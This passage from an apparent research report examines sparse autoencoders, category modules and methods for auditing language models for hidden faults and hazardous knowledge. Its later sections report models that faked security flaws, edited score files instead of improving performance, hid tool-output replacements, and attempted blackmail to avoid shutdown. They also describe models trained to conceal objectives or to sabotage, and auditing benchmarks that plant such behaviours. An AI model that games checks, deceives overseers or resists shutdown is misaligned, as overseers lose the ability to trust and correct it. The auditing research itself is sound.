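Konkle and Alvarez tested something close to this last danger. They overlaid photographs from two categories and set the feedback to favour a chosen category. When that category was present, feedback based on its typical pattern raised correct identification from 5.1% on the unsteered first pass to 51.8%. When it was absent, the network almost never reported it. False reports increased in similar networks trained with feedback that added to the lower layers instead of multiplying them. This supports using multiplicative gating rather than addition to avoid false reports, but the experiment didn't measure how much real evidence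 a gate can hide.

A later pass can also correct a wrong whole. In one of the paper's examples, the network classified a moth on some leaves as a fig on the first pass and corrected the mistake on the second. For ordinary photographs, the second pass was more accurate on average in all three networks built for the paper. But feedback could still have strengthened a mistake on some images, and an auditor would want to find those.

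### Recording activity before and after inhibition

One response is to keep the latents' values from both before and after they inhibit each other. None of these studies tested this as an auditing method, so what follows is analysis based on the car example.

Recording each value before and after inhibition removes the main ambiguity. For an ordinary car, the wheel value is 1 before inhibition and 0 after, so the network had evidence of a wheel and the car accounted for it. The value is 0 both times for an input without a wheel, and it falls from 1.5 to 0.44 for a car with a prominent wheel. With predictive feedback, a rise from 0 to 0.4 would mean that the network had filled in the part. An auditor could use the first value to name latents and the second to look for unexpected features.

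Work on face areas suggests that the distinction matters in practice. An earlier study averaged responses over about 200 milliseconds and concluded that neurons in the central area prefer unusual facial features. Issa and colleagues suggest that these neurons may prefer ordinary faces at first and respond to errors later. If so, averaging the two periods produced a misleading label. Yuille and Mottaghi's algorithm already computes both kinds of value. It scores each part from the image alone, then uses the object's context to select which parts to keep.

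The values from before inhibition can also mislead an auditor. A loose wheel gives the car latent an initial reading of 0.71 because the two directions overlap, so a monitor that flagged every strong early reading would report many cars that aren't there. In a model that suppresses features internally, the early values also show only what evidence was available, not what the later layers used. To find out whether the hidden wheel affected the answer, the auditor would still have to restore the wheel by blocking the car's inhibition of it, then check whether the answer changed.

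## Which assumptions about category boundaries fail in general-purpose models

Even an auditor who could record every feature, including the suppressed ones, would have to decide which category each one belongs to. A classifier's list of classes makes that fairly easy. A general-purpose language model uses the same weights to write code, translate and give medical advice, and several common assumptions about categories are false or only partly true for it.

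### A feature belongs to one category

Sorting features into modules assumes that each feature belongs to one category. Some nearly do, such as the channels that ResNet-50 uses for black widows, but many of the features a language model uses in reasoning apply to several subjects.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that stand for concepts the model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. If *h*_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text, the lens uses

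*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t over prompts and over all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards

Multiplying *J*_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. The direction for "France" is the one that, on average, most quickly raises the model's tendency to output "France", now or later.

The team then swapped the France direction for the China direction inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. This one swap changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps produced the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst, so the evidence for sharing is much stronger for some concepts than for others.

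Features can also serve several languages. When the team asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered "big" in Chinese, but the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" were active in its middle layers. Replacing them with the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". An auditor who removed those directions as part of an English module would probably damage the model's Chinese too.

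Gurnee and colleagues call this set of directions a workspace, after a neuroscience theory in which specialised processors in the brain work separately and post some of their results to a shared space that the others can read. They say they have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of separate modules, though the analogy suggests that it might, with shared features confined to the workspace. The workspace is small, typically holding about 25 active directions at a time and accounting for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. When the team removed the strongest ten directions at each position, the model still did well on multiple-choice questions and judging sentiment, but it failed almost completely on questions that need two steps of reasoning. Anthropic, which did the research, says that grammar and simple facts don't depend on the workspace either.

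Another of their experiments shows how an auditor could fail to notice that a module is incomplete. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". The model then identified the passage as French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the same language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. An auditor who deleted the "Spanish" direction and then only asked questions about the language might wrongly conclude that the deletion had removed all of the model's knowledge of Spanish.

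All of this comes from Anthropic's own models, and the basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. The work has had some outside scrutiny. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of questions that led the team to change its draft.

### The dispute over the visual cortex

Neuroscientists looked for category-specific modules in the human visual system long before anyone looked for them in language models. In *The Fusiform Face Area* (1997), Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun scanned people's brains and found a patch on the underside that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects, a property called selectivity in work on neural networks.

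Haxby and colleagues (2001) challenged the modular reading in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*. They compared patterns of activity across a region much wider than the face patch while people looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs and other objects. The pattern for chairs in one half of the scans resembled the chair pattern in the other half more than it did the patterns for other categories. The researchers could usually identify a category from these patterns even after excluding the areas that responded most strongly to it. Information about faces therefore extends beyond the face patch, which suggests that the patch lacks coverage.

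Defenders of the face area answer that the brain may not use all the information a researcher can extract from a scan. The same objection applies to classifiers trained on experts' outputs. Damage and stimulation are better evidence of what the brain uses. Some people with brain injuries can no longer recognise faces but still recognise most objects, and in 1997 Moscovitch and colleagues described a patient with the opposite problem. In 2012, Parvizi and colleagues passed a weak current through face-selective sites in one patient's brain. The patient reported that the face in front of him became distorted, while other objects changed much less.

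Researchers can also agree on where a module is but disagree about what it does. Gauthier and colleagues reported in 2000 that the face area responds more strongly to birds in bird experts and to cars in car experts. They argued that the area handles expertise in telling similar things apart, and that it responds to faces because nearly everyone is an expert in them.

The brain seems to have partly separate regions for some categories. But searches have found these regions for only a few categories, including faces, bodies and places, and not for most everyday ones, such as chairs. Faces are also unusually important to people, so they may be a poor guide to how a brain or a network handles subjects in general.

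### Categories form a tree

Several structured dictionaries, including the H-SAE, arrange features in a tree by giving each specific latent exactly one parent. This works well for much of biology, where every sparrow is a bird and every bird is an animal.

Albert Einstein is harder to place in a tree because he was a scientist, a German and a celebrity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found a latent for Einstein in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. They trained a second, smaller SAE to rebuild the directions of all 49,152 latents in the first. The second SAE used an average of four of its 2,304 entries for each latent. The entries for Einstein concerned scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Those for a rugby latent included sports, Ireland and words that start with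 R.

When a language model saw only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts are therefore informative, but the second SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, designed an SAE that lets each latent have no parents, one parent or several. It judges a set of candidate parents as a whole. All of them must be active on most inputs where the child is active, and together they must approximate what the child adds to the reconstruction. If the child adds the vector *v* and the parents' vectors sum to *u*, the score is

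score = 1 − (average of ‖*v* − *u*‖²) / (average of ‖*v*‖²)

Suppose the child adds (2, 2, 1) and two possible parents add (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Either parent alone leaves a squared error of 5 out of 9, for a score of 0.44. Together they leave an error of 1 out of 9 and score 0.89, so the method selects the pair. The child must also improve on its parents' reconstruction, as the 1 in its third position does here. Otherwise, a blend of two features would count as their child. The method uses the resulting graph to retrain the dictionary, then builds a new graph, and repeats this until both stabilize.

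In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 23.55% of the latents with at least one parent had two or three. The share was 24.82% with biomedical text and 32.81% in another model, Qwen3.5-2B. The biomedical result rules out the explanation that latents have several parents only when the text mixes many subjects.

One latent fires on references to the appellant in a lawsuit. Its three parents respond to the language of appeal courts, to the words "appeal" and "appellant", and to the parties in a lawsuit. In new text, all three parents were active at 442 of the 484 positions where the child fired, and at only six others. The child fired at no more than 38% of the positions where any given parent was active. A tree allows each latent only one parent, so it would have to drop two of these and lose most of this precision.

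This matters for modules only if the parents belong in different ones. All three would probably fit in a law module, although the latent for "appeal" also fires on uses of the word that have nothing to do with law. The percentages count parents, not subjects, so they don't measure how often a latent spans two modules. Some of the relations also don't make sense. A language model that judged them without knowing which method had produced them accepted 75% of those with several parents and 77% of those with one.

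About three quarters of the latents with parents have only one, which gives some support to a tree structure. The bigger difficulty is that 65% of all active latents have neither parents nor children. Some of these may have relatives that the strict criteria missed, but as things stand, neither a tree nor a more flexible graph puts them in any category.

### Membership is all or nothing

On the classical view, a category has a definition, and a thing either meets it or doesn't. This works for odd numbers and for tokens that start with S. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein argued that it fails for ordinary words such as "game". Chess, football and patience have overlapping similarities but no single common property that makes them all games. Members of a family resemble each other in the same way, with some sharing a nose and others a way of walking.

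Rosch's psychology experiments in the 1970s supported this idea. People rated robins as better examples of birds than penguins, and they confirmed that a robin is a bird more quickly than that a penguin is. She and Mervis found in *Family Resemblances* (1975) that the items people consider typical of a category share more attributes with its other members.

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman replied in defence of the classical view in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983). They found that people also rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, with 3 ahead of 447, although both are equally odd. Typicality ratings therefore don't show that membership comes in degrees. A penguin can be an unusual bird and still be fully a bird. This is a good argument for sharp boundaries where a definition exists, but it doesn't supply a definition for "game", or for "medicine", which shades into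 nutrition, veterinary advice and hospital dramas.

A category without a definition may also have no unit of its own in a network. Yudkowsky's essay *Neural Categories* (2008) imagines objects called bleggs, which are usually blue, egg-shaped and furry, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. One possible network links every property directly to every other, so "blegg" is only a stable pattern of activity and there is no blegg unit to inspect or remove. Another network links each property to a central blegg unit. With five properties, this takes five links rather than ten, and with 100 it takes 100 rather than 4,950. Yudkowsky guessed that brains are closer to the version with a central unit, because it needs fewer links and is faster.

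Language models offer some evidence for both gradual and all-or-nothing representations. Gurnee and colleagues blended the inputs for two country names in sentences such as one about wanting to visit the country. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. So a model can turn an ambiguous input into an all-or-nothing choice between two particular countries, but the experiment didn't test how models decide whether something belongs to a broader category.

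They also had the model read long lists of words. After eight animals, the lens mostly showed animal names, including some not yet in the list. The team concluded that the model was representing the category through its members. When the list switched to colours, the animal names almost disappeared after a single word. This looks more like the network without a central unit, though a separate "animal" feature could exist outside the directions the lens picks up. If the model represents a category only through its members, an auditor can't remove the category without removing them too.

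### The units stay the same

An inventory of medical latents would be of little use if another team using the same model and method produced a different one. Larger SAEs are expected to split the latents of smaller ones, but Leask and colleagues asked whether they also capture features that smaller ones miss entirely. They trained eight SAEs of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 small. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the SAE with 768.

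To test whether these latents carried new information, the team added latents from the larger dictionary one at a time to the smaller one. Latents without a close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, while the others tended to worsen it because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice. One of the new latents fired on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's average error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller dictionary was evidently missing information, not just describing it more coarsely.

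The latents an SAE learns also depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that when only the seed changed between runs of a large SAE on Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only about 30% of their latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a similar comparison, pairing the latents of two SAEs one to one. It counts a pair as shared only if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both produce that pair, with a similarity above 0.7 in each case.

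Later work has tried to make the latents more stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) requires the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be 1. This reduces the number of ways to represent the same thing, and it significantly improved agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B for both TopK and ordinary SAEs. The paper also warns that an earlier design, the archetypal SAE, had seemed more stable because different runs were given the same starting point.

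Latents that differ between runs can still describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose one run covers a plane with three latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another run uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent's closest match in the other run has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none counts as shared, yet both sets can reconstruct every point in the plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) similarly found that groups of latents in real SAEs spanned subspaces that recurred between runs, even when the individual latents did not.

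This is the most promising answer to instability, because an auditor could define a module as a space and ignore the particular latents that describe it. The auditor would still have to show that the space corresponds to a category, since a stable plane could contain both medicine and football. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a latent is right, either. The training loss favours feature absorption, so two runs could both learn an animal latent that doesn't activate on dogs.

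### Each feature is a single direction

A direction is a natural way to represent something that varies in degree, such as how French a text is, but it is less suitable for things that repeat in a cycle. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reports a group of latents in GPT-2 whose reconstructions of weekday names form a circle. Leask and colleagues cite this result as a structure that SAEs can learn.

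To see why a circle is a problem, we can place the seven days at equal distances around one, with Monday at (1, 0). The coordinates are then:

| Day | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along the horizontal direction, as do Thursday and Friday. But if an auditor removes that direction, the vertical one still has a different value for every day, so all the information about the day remains, although later layers might not be able to use it in that form. With both directions, the network can also move forward two days by rotating the point two sevenths of a turn.

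This is one of the easier failures to handle when building modules. A calendar module can contain both directions, as long as the auditor treats them as one feature and removes them together. Noticing that they belong together is harder, because an SAE may represent the circle with a separate latent for each day.

### The subject decides what matters

Removing a module makes a model safer only if the danger lies in the module's subject. That is roughly true of a detailed recipe for a nerve agent, which has very few harmless uses, but most hazardous knowledge has more. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is an ingredient in explosives, but it is also a common fertiliser, so a model needs to know about it to advise farmers. The chemistry is the same for both uses, but the purpose differs, and often so does the person asking.

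The kind of access control GRAM allows only partly solves the problem. It works best when only one profession needs the knowledge. It doesn't help much with knowledge about fertiliser, and it offers no protection against a virologist with bad intentions.

Behaviour such as deception is even less tied to a subject. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on Claude Opus 4.6 during safety tests. In a coding session, the model failed to find a real security flaw and decided to plant an invented one, and the lens showed "panic" and "fake". In another test, it changed a file of performance scores instead of improving the performance, and the lens showed "manipulation". When it secretly replaced a tool's incorrect output, the lens showed "hiding" and "secret". An audit of the model's knowledge of programming, statistics or tools would not cover these behaviours.

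A developer could respond by treating deception as its own category, but the repeated appearance of words like "fake" is limited support for this, because "fake" also appeared when the model was doing nothing wrong. It was prominent when Claude Opus 4.5 recognised that some search results were meant to manipulate it. It also appeared when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read an invented story in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, apparently because the model suspected a test.

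In that last case, the researchers removed "fake" along with other directions for artificial situations, such as "fictional" and "simulation". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the removal and in 13 afterwards. Deleting the "fake" direction as part of a deception module might therefore make the model behave worse, though the experiment doesn't isolate that direction's effect. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that the lens could miss well-practised misbehaviour, because it might not pass through the workspace.

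### What finer categories would repair

Dividing categories more finely helps when the original label was too broad. The CLIP latent for "pool" combines swimming with billiards, and separating the two would let a developer remove one and keep the other. Veterinary advice could have its own category, so developers wouldn't have to decide whether it counts as medicine. Finer categories leave fewer important cases near a boundary, although the boundary still isn't sharp.

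Finer categories can also handle some latents with several parents. References to appellants could go in a small category for appeals, and the few features that concern both law and medicine could go in one for medical law. But twenty subjects have 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, and each new category would need its own tests. It may be more practical to let a feature belong to several modules and accept that removing one module will affect the others.

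Finer categories would not separate a feature that the model shares between them. An auditor could file "France" under geography, languages and politics, but if the model uses one direction for all three, there is still only one direction to remove. Finer categories would be worse for the days of the week, because seven separate labels would hide the order that the circle represents. Instability between seeds also needs a different remedy, because adding categories doesn't make two dictionaries contain the same latents for each category.

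Dividing subjects more finely would not solve the problems of dual use and deception either. The same facts about ammonium nitrate are useful to both farmers and bomb-makers, however narrowly a developer defines a category in chemistry. Splitting programming into Java and Lisp would still leave a model able to invent a security flaw in either language.

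## What an audit by module can and cannot establish

An audit by module can check a narrow claim, such as "these latents contain what the model knows about virology, and removing them leaves its other abilities intact". It can't establish whether a model is safe in general, because no list of subjects covers deception, or knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses.

### An audit in six steps

| Step | What the auditor does | Test it serves |
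|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixes the category and its test inputs | All four |
| 2 | Lists the module's contents and the inputs that activate them | Selectivity |
| 3 | Ablates the module and tests the other categories | Independence |
| 4 | Runs the module alone, apart from named shared parts | Sufficiency |
| 5 | Searches outside the module for the same information | Coverage |
| 6 | Repeats steps 2 to 5 on unfamiliar data | All four |

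The auditor should define the category before looking inside the model, because otherwise it is easy to fit the definition to whatever the module contains. For virology, that means deciding in advance whether vaccine policy and diseases of cattle count. The auditor should also use different texts to find the module and to test it. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) chose latents to suppress by comparing dangerous biology with safe biology, and warns that this probably inflates its method's score slightly on harmless subjects close to biology, such as human ageing.

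In the second step, ranking latents by how much the model's predictions worsen when each is switched off can be unreliable. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the top-ranked latents are often accidents of training. Many language models produce a few activations so large that most of the variation in a layer lies along one direction. An SAE that limits only the number of active latents can rebuild that direction in countless ways, and the result differs between training runs. In badly affected models, about 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 chosen at random. When Delisle and Tan left out latents that point even slightly along the dominant direction, which made up less than 4% of the active dictionary, between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recurred.

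For the ablation, the auditor should test neighbouring subjects such as immunology and compare the damage with the damage caused by removing a random set of the same size. When the module runs alone, the auditor should report which shared parts stayed on.

The fifth step is the hardest, because the missing information could be anywhere in the model. Feature absorption alone can keep a virology latent from firing on some viruses. An auditor can train a probe for virology on what remains after the ablation, then retrain the model briefly on a few virology texts. If the ability returns much faster than in a model that never learned the subject, the module lacked coverage. Deletion after gradient routing has done fairly well on this kind of test, but only for subjects that developers labelled before training.

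### When separate checks are enough

Modules save work only if an auditor can check them one at a time. A layer with 128 experts, of which 8 run for each token, has 128 parts to inspect, but the number of different sets that could run together is

128! / (8! × 120!) ≈ 1.43 trillion

Checking every possible set of experts in one layer would take about 45 years at a thousand sets per second, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers. The router will never select most of these sets, but nobody can list in advance the ones it will select.

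Suppose a neuron in a later layer fires only when its input exceeds 0.5, and each of eight active experts adds 0.1. If the auditor runs one expert alone, the input is 0.1 and the neuron stays off. If the auditor removes one expert from the eight, the input is 0.7 and the neuron stays on. Each expert looks irrelevant in both checks, although the eight together switch the neuron on.

Checking experts separately works when such interactions are small. Suppose removing any one expert changes a test score by at most 0.01, and the effect of removing any two together is within 0.001 of the sum of their separate effects. A set of eight contains 28 pairs, so removing all eight changes the score by at most 0.08 + 0.028 = 0.108, provided that larger groups add no further effects. To establish the limit on pairs, the auditor would have to test all 8,128 pairs of experts, which is feasible. In practice,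 the auditor can only sample larger groups to see whether the assumption about them fails.

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so zero failures in *n* trials gives 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*. That limit is 1% after 300 trials without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a model that answers ten million requests a day would fail about 10,000 times a day.

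The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the trials. Three hundred rewordings of one question are not 300 independent trials, and someone trying to extract dangerous information will not pick questions at random.

### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers usually test auditing methods on models in which they have planted a fault, so that they know the right answer. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective without being told what it was. The tools in this exercise included SAEs, behavioural tests and analysis of data, so the teams' success doesn't by itself measure what SAEs contributed.

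AuditBench makes that comparison more directly. It has 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them were then trained not to confess, with either weaker or stronger training. An automated investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, questioning the model and making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour each time.

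With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write many varied openings of raw text, which the audited model then continued. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, the five tools that read or changed activations lowered the investigator's success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone.

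SAEs did help in some cases. One group of models argued against AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. For the version trained on documents with the weaker concealment, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat. With SAEs, latents about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 15 with the text-continuation tool.

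The SAE's poor result may be partly the investigator agent's fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given test cases. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to make fuller use of such evidence. The SAE tool also drew its latents from only 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered a rare behaviour. However, a tool that describes activations in ordinary language used the same number of generic prompts and did better.

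*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar ranking with models that use a fact but deny knowing it. One model, for example, gives advice suited to a woman but says it has no information about the user's gender. The most effective technique was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. SAEs also consistently helped an automated auditor guess the secret, though they helped less.

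Latents can still contain the answer when the model's output doesn't. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a model gave hints about the secret word "smile" without saying it, and a single latent for that word fired strongly throughout the response. This is encouraging for an auditor who already suspects a secret word and knows where to look, but most of the problems in AuditBench are harder.

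### Latents against linear probes

If an SAE finds the concepts a model uses, a few of its latents should be enough to detect a concept that matters for safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by trying to detect user prompts with a harmful purpose. They compared the SAE approach with a linear probe on layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

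They made the task hard by changing the prompts. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to get round the model's refusals. Some harmful-looking requests were made innocent, for example by having the user ask only for a word count. The team kept certain jailbreaks and disguises out of training, then tested each method on them and on other sets of prompts to see how well it handled unfamiliar cases.

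They found that latents did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. They had expected the reverse, since a handful of meaningful latents should leave less room for accidental patterns. The probe was almost perfect, with a score above 0.999, where 1 means that it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A single latent couldn't fit the training examples well. About 20 latents together could, but their scores on unfamiliar prompts were distinctly lower than the probe's. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

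Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. Or the model may represent it simply while the SAE misses some of the necessary directions. They can't tell which is right, but either way the SAE wouldn't give an auditor a short list of latents for harmful intent. The result was one reason they gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

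A broader comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), found that SAEs sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same team recalls that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

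The best reply in defence of SAEs is that a probe needs labelled examples of the fault, whereas an SAE can reveal something nobody thought to label. This happened in Smith and colleagues' own project at DeepMind, where a latent for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably improved the linear probe as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* argues that simpler methods can find such flaws too, but Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed this one with probes alone. They still keep SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour.

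Some poor results may also come from choosing the wrong latents. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five latents chosen by the usual importance ranking, and never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With their corrected ranking, the success rates were 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively. The correction helped, but two of those rates are still very low.

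### Editing latents to remove knowledge

An auditor who finds hazardous knowledge may try to remove it, most directly by switching off the relevant latents. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) examined a latent in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that fires on natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Setting this latent to zero had no noticeable effect on the model's answer to a biology question.

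Farrell and colleagues had more success removing knowledge by clamping, which means holding a latent at a chosen value whatever the input. Only the biology latents removed knowledge with little other damage. When the team clamped random latents that were active on the same question, some had no effect and others removed knowledge but caused large side effects. Smith and colleagues nevertheless count this study among the negative results that made them less optimistic about SAEs.

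Later methods reduce the side effects by intervening only when the input seems to concern the forbidden subject. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), clamping 10 to 20 latents brought a model close to the best possible removal on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology, while preserving over 99% of its MMLU performance. Twenty latents worked best for both biology and cybersecurity. With ten, the method sometimes failed to detect a dangerous input, and with thirty, it began to harm performance on other subjects when the clamp was strong. Any module involves the same trade-off between coverage of its own subject and independence from others.

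This is a good answer to the objection about side effects, but it controls access to the knowledge without erasing it from the weights. *Don't Forget It!* acknowledges that anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the edit. The method therefore suits a company that serves a model from its own computers, but not an open release.

### What the dictionary leaves out

All these methods work with the part of an activation that the dictionary reconstructs. The remainder, called the residual, belongs to no latent, so even a complete inventory of the dictionary's latents and modules would omit it. If the auditor adds the residual back after an ablation, any virology information in it stays in the model. Dropping the residual may make the model worse at everything, which makes it hard to judge whether the modules are independent.

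Published figures can make this gap look negligible. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations, but about 99.89% of that variance lay along the one dominant direction, which is easy to rebuild. If *w* is the share of variance in that direction, then

total unexplained ≈ (1 − *w*) × share unexplained elsewhere

The same SAEs left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, but that variance is only 0.11% of the total, so the unexplained part is about 0.04% of the total. Across the models tested, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing the dominant direction before training cut the error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models.

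The problem is much smaller in some published dictionaries. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the typical error outside the dominant direction was 2% to 5% larger than the reported error, but in the newer Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice the reported error. An auditor should ask for both figures.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) predicted about half of the residual from the original activation with a linear formula, so the residual is not just noise. They also found that larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same passages as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary may not fill the gaps an auditor cares about. Some studies fit a curve to the error as dictionaries grow, and the curve levels off above zero. Shi and colleagues caution that such a floor describes the fitted curve and doesn't prove that no other method could reduce the error further.

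The missing part matters most on unfamiliar data. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes for harmful intent on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Dorrell shows why training can leave a feature out permanently. If the feature varies widely while a latent is off, adjusting that latent slightly to include it does not lower the training loss. When Dorrell applied SAEs trained on English web text to computer code, the residual contained recognisable structure, most clearly in how the code used whitespace.

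An auditor can search the residual directly. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one dictionary on several models that researchers have already studied. For a new model, they fit only a decoder, subtract everything the shared dictionary can reconstruct, and train a small SAE on the rest. Here the residual is whatever the reference models' features don't account for, which is 59% of the variance in Mistral and 73% in Qwen-2.5.

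They planted three objectives in each of those models, including the promotion of an invented dessert brand. They then ranked latents by the difference in activation between transcripts with and without the planted behaviour. A latent for the planted objective came first in every run, whereas the best such latent from an ordinary SAE ranked 12th in Mistral. Suppressing six directions from the residual cut the behaviour from 100% of relevant answers to zero and had no effect on the control prompts.

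That is the strongest result here for a feature-based audit, but Wu and Che's prompts already made the models display the behaviour, so the method found the cause of a known problem. It would also miss a fault that all the reference models share, because the fault would count as normal in their dictionary.

### Finding a fault and ruling faults out

One reproducible example is enough to prove that a model has a fault, even if an unreliable tool led to it. A latent labelled "deception" is only a lead, but if an auditor follows it up with a question and the model lies in reply, the lie is evidence whether or not the label is accurate. An SAE that misses most faults can therefore still be worth running.

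The value of a clean result depends on how likely the audit was to find a fault. In AuditBench, success averaged 51.3% across tools on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. If 10% of models have a hidden fault and the audit never raises a false alarm, a clean result would lower the chance of a fault from 10% to about 5% at the first rate, but only to about 8% at the second. Nobody knows which type a future commercial model will resemble. The faults in all the AuditBench models also came from narrow extra training, which may make these models unusually easy to audit.

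Even a perfect record can be weak evidence when an audit has been tested on only a few models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an automated agent caught all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. The rule of 3/*n* is too rough for such small numbers, but an exact calculation shows that three successes out of three are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. The three models also had not been trained to hide the sabotage. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent missed three of ten planted behaviours despite holding hundreds of probing conversations.

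A certificate for a module can still be useful if it is specific. A developer could state that, after the virology module was removed, a model answered none of 3,000 independently sampled virology questions correctly, so it would probably answer fewer than 0.1% of such questions correctly. The questions would have to be open-ended, since a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. A buyer could check the claim by drawing new questions from the same source. The developer would need a separate set of attacks and a separate figure for prompts written by someone determined to recover the knowledge.
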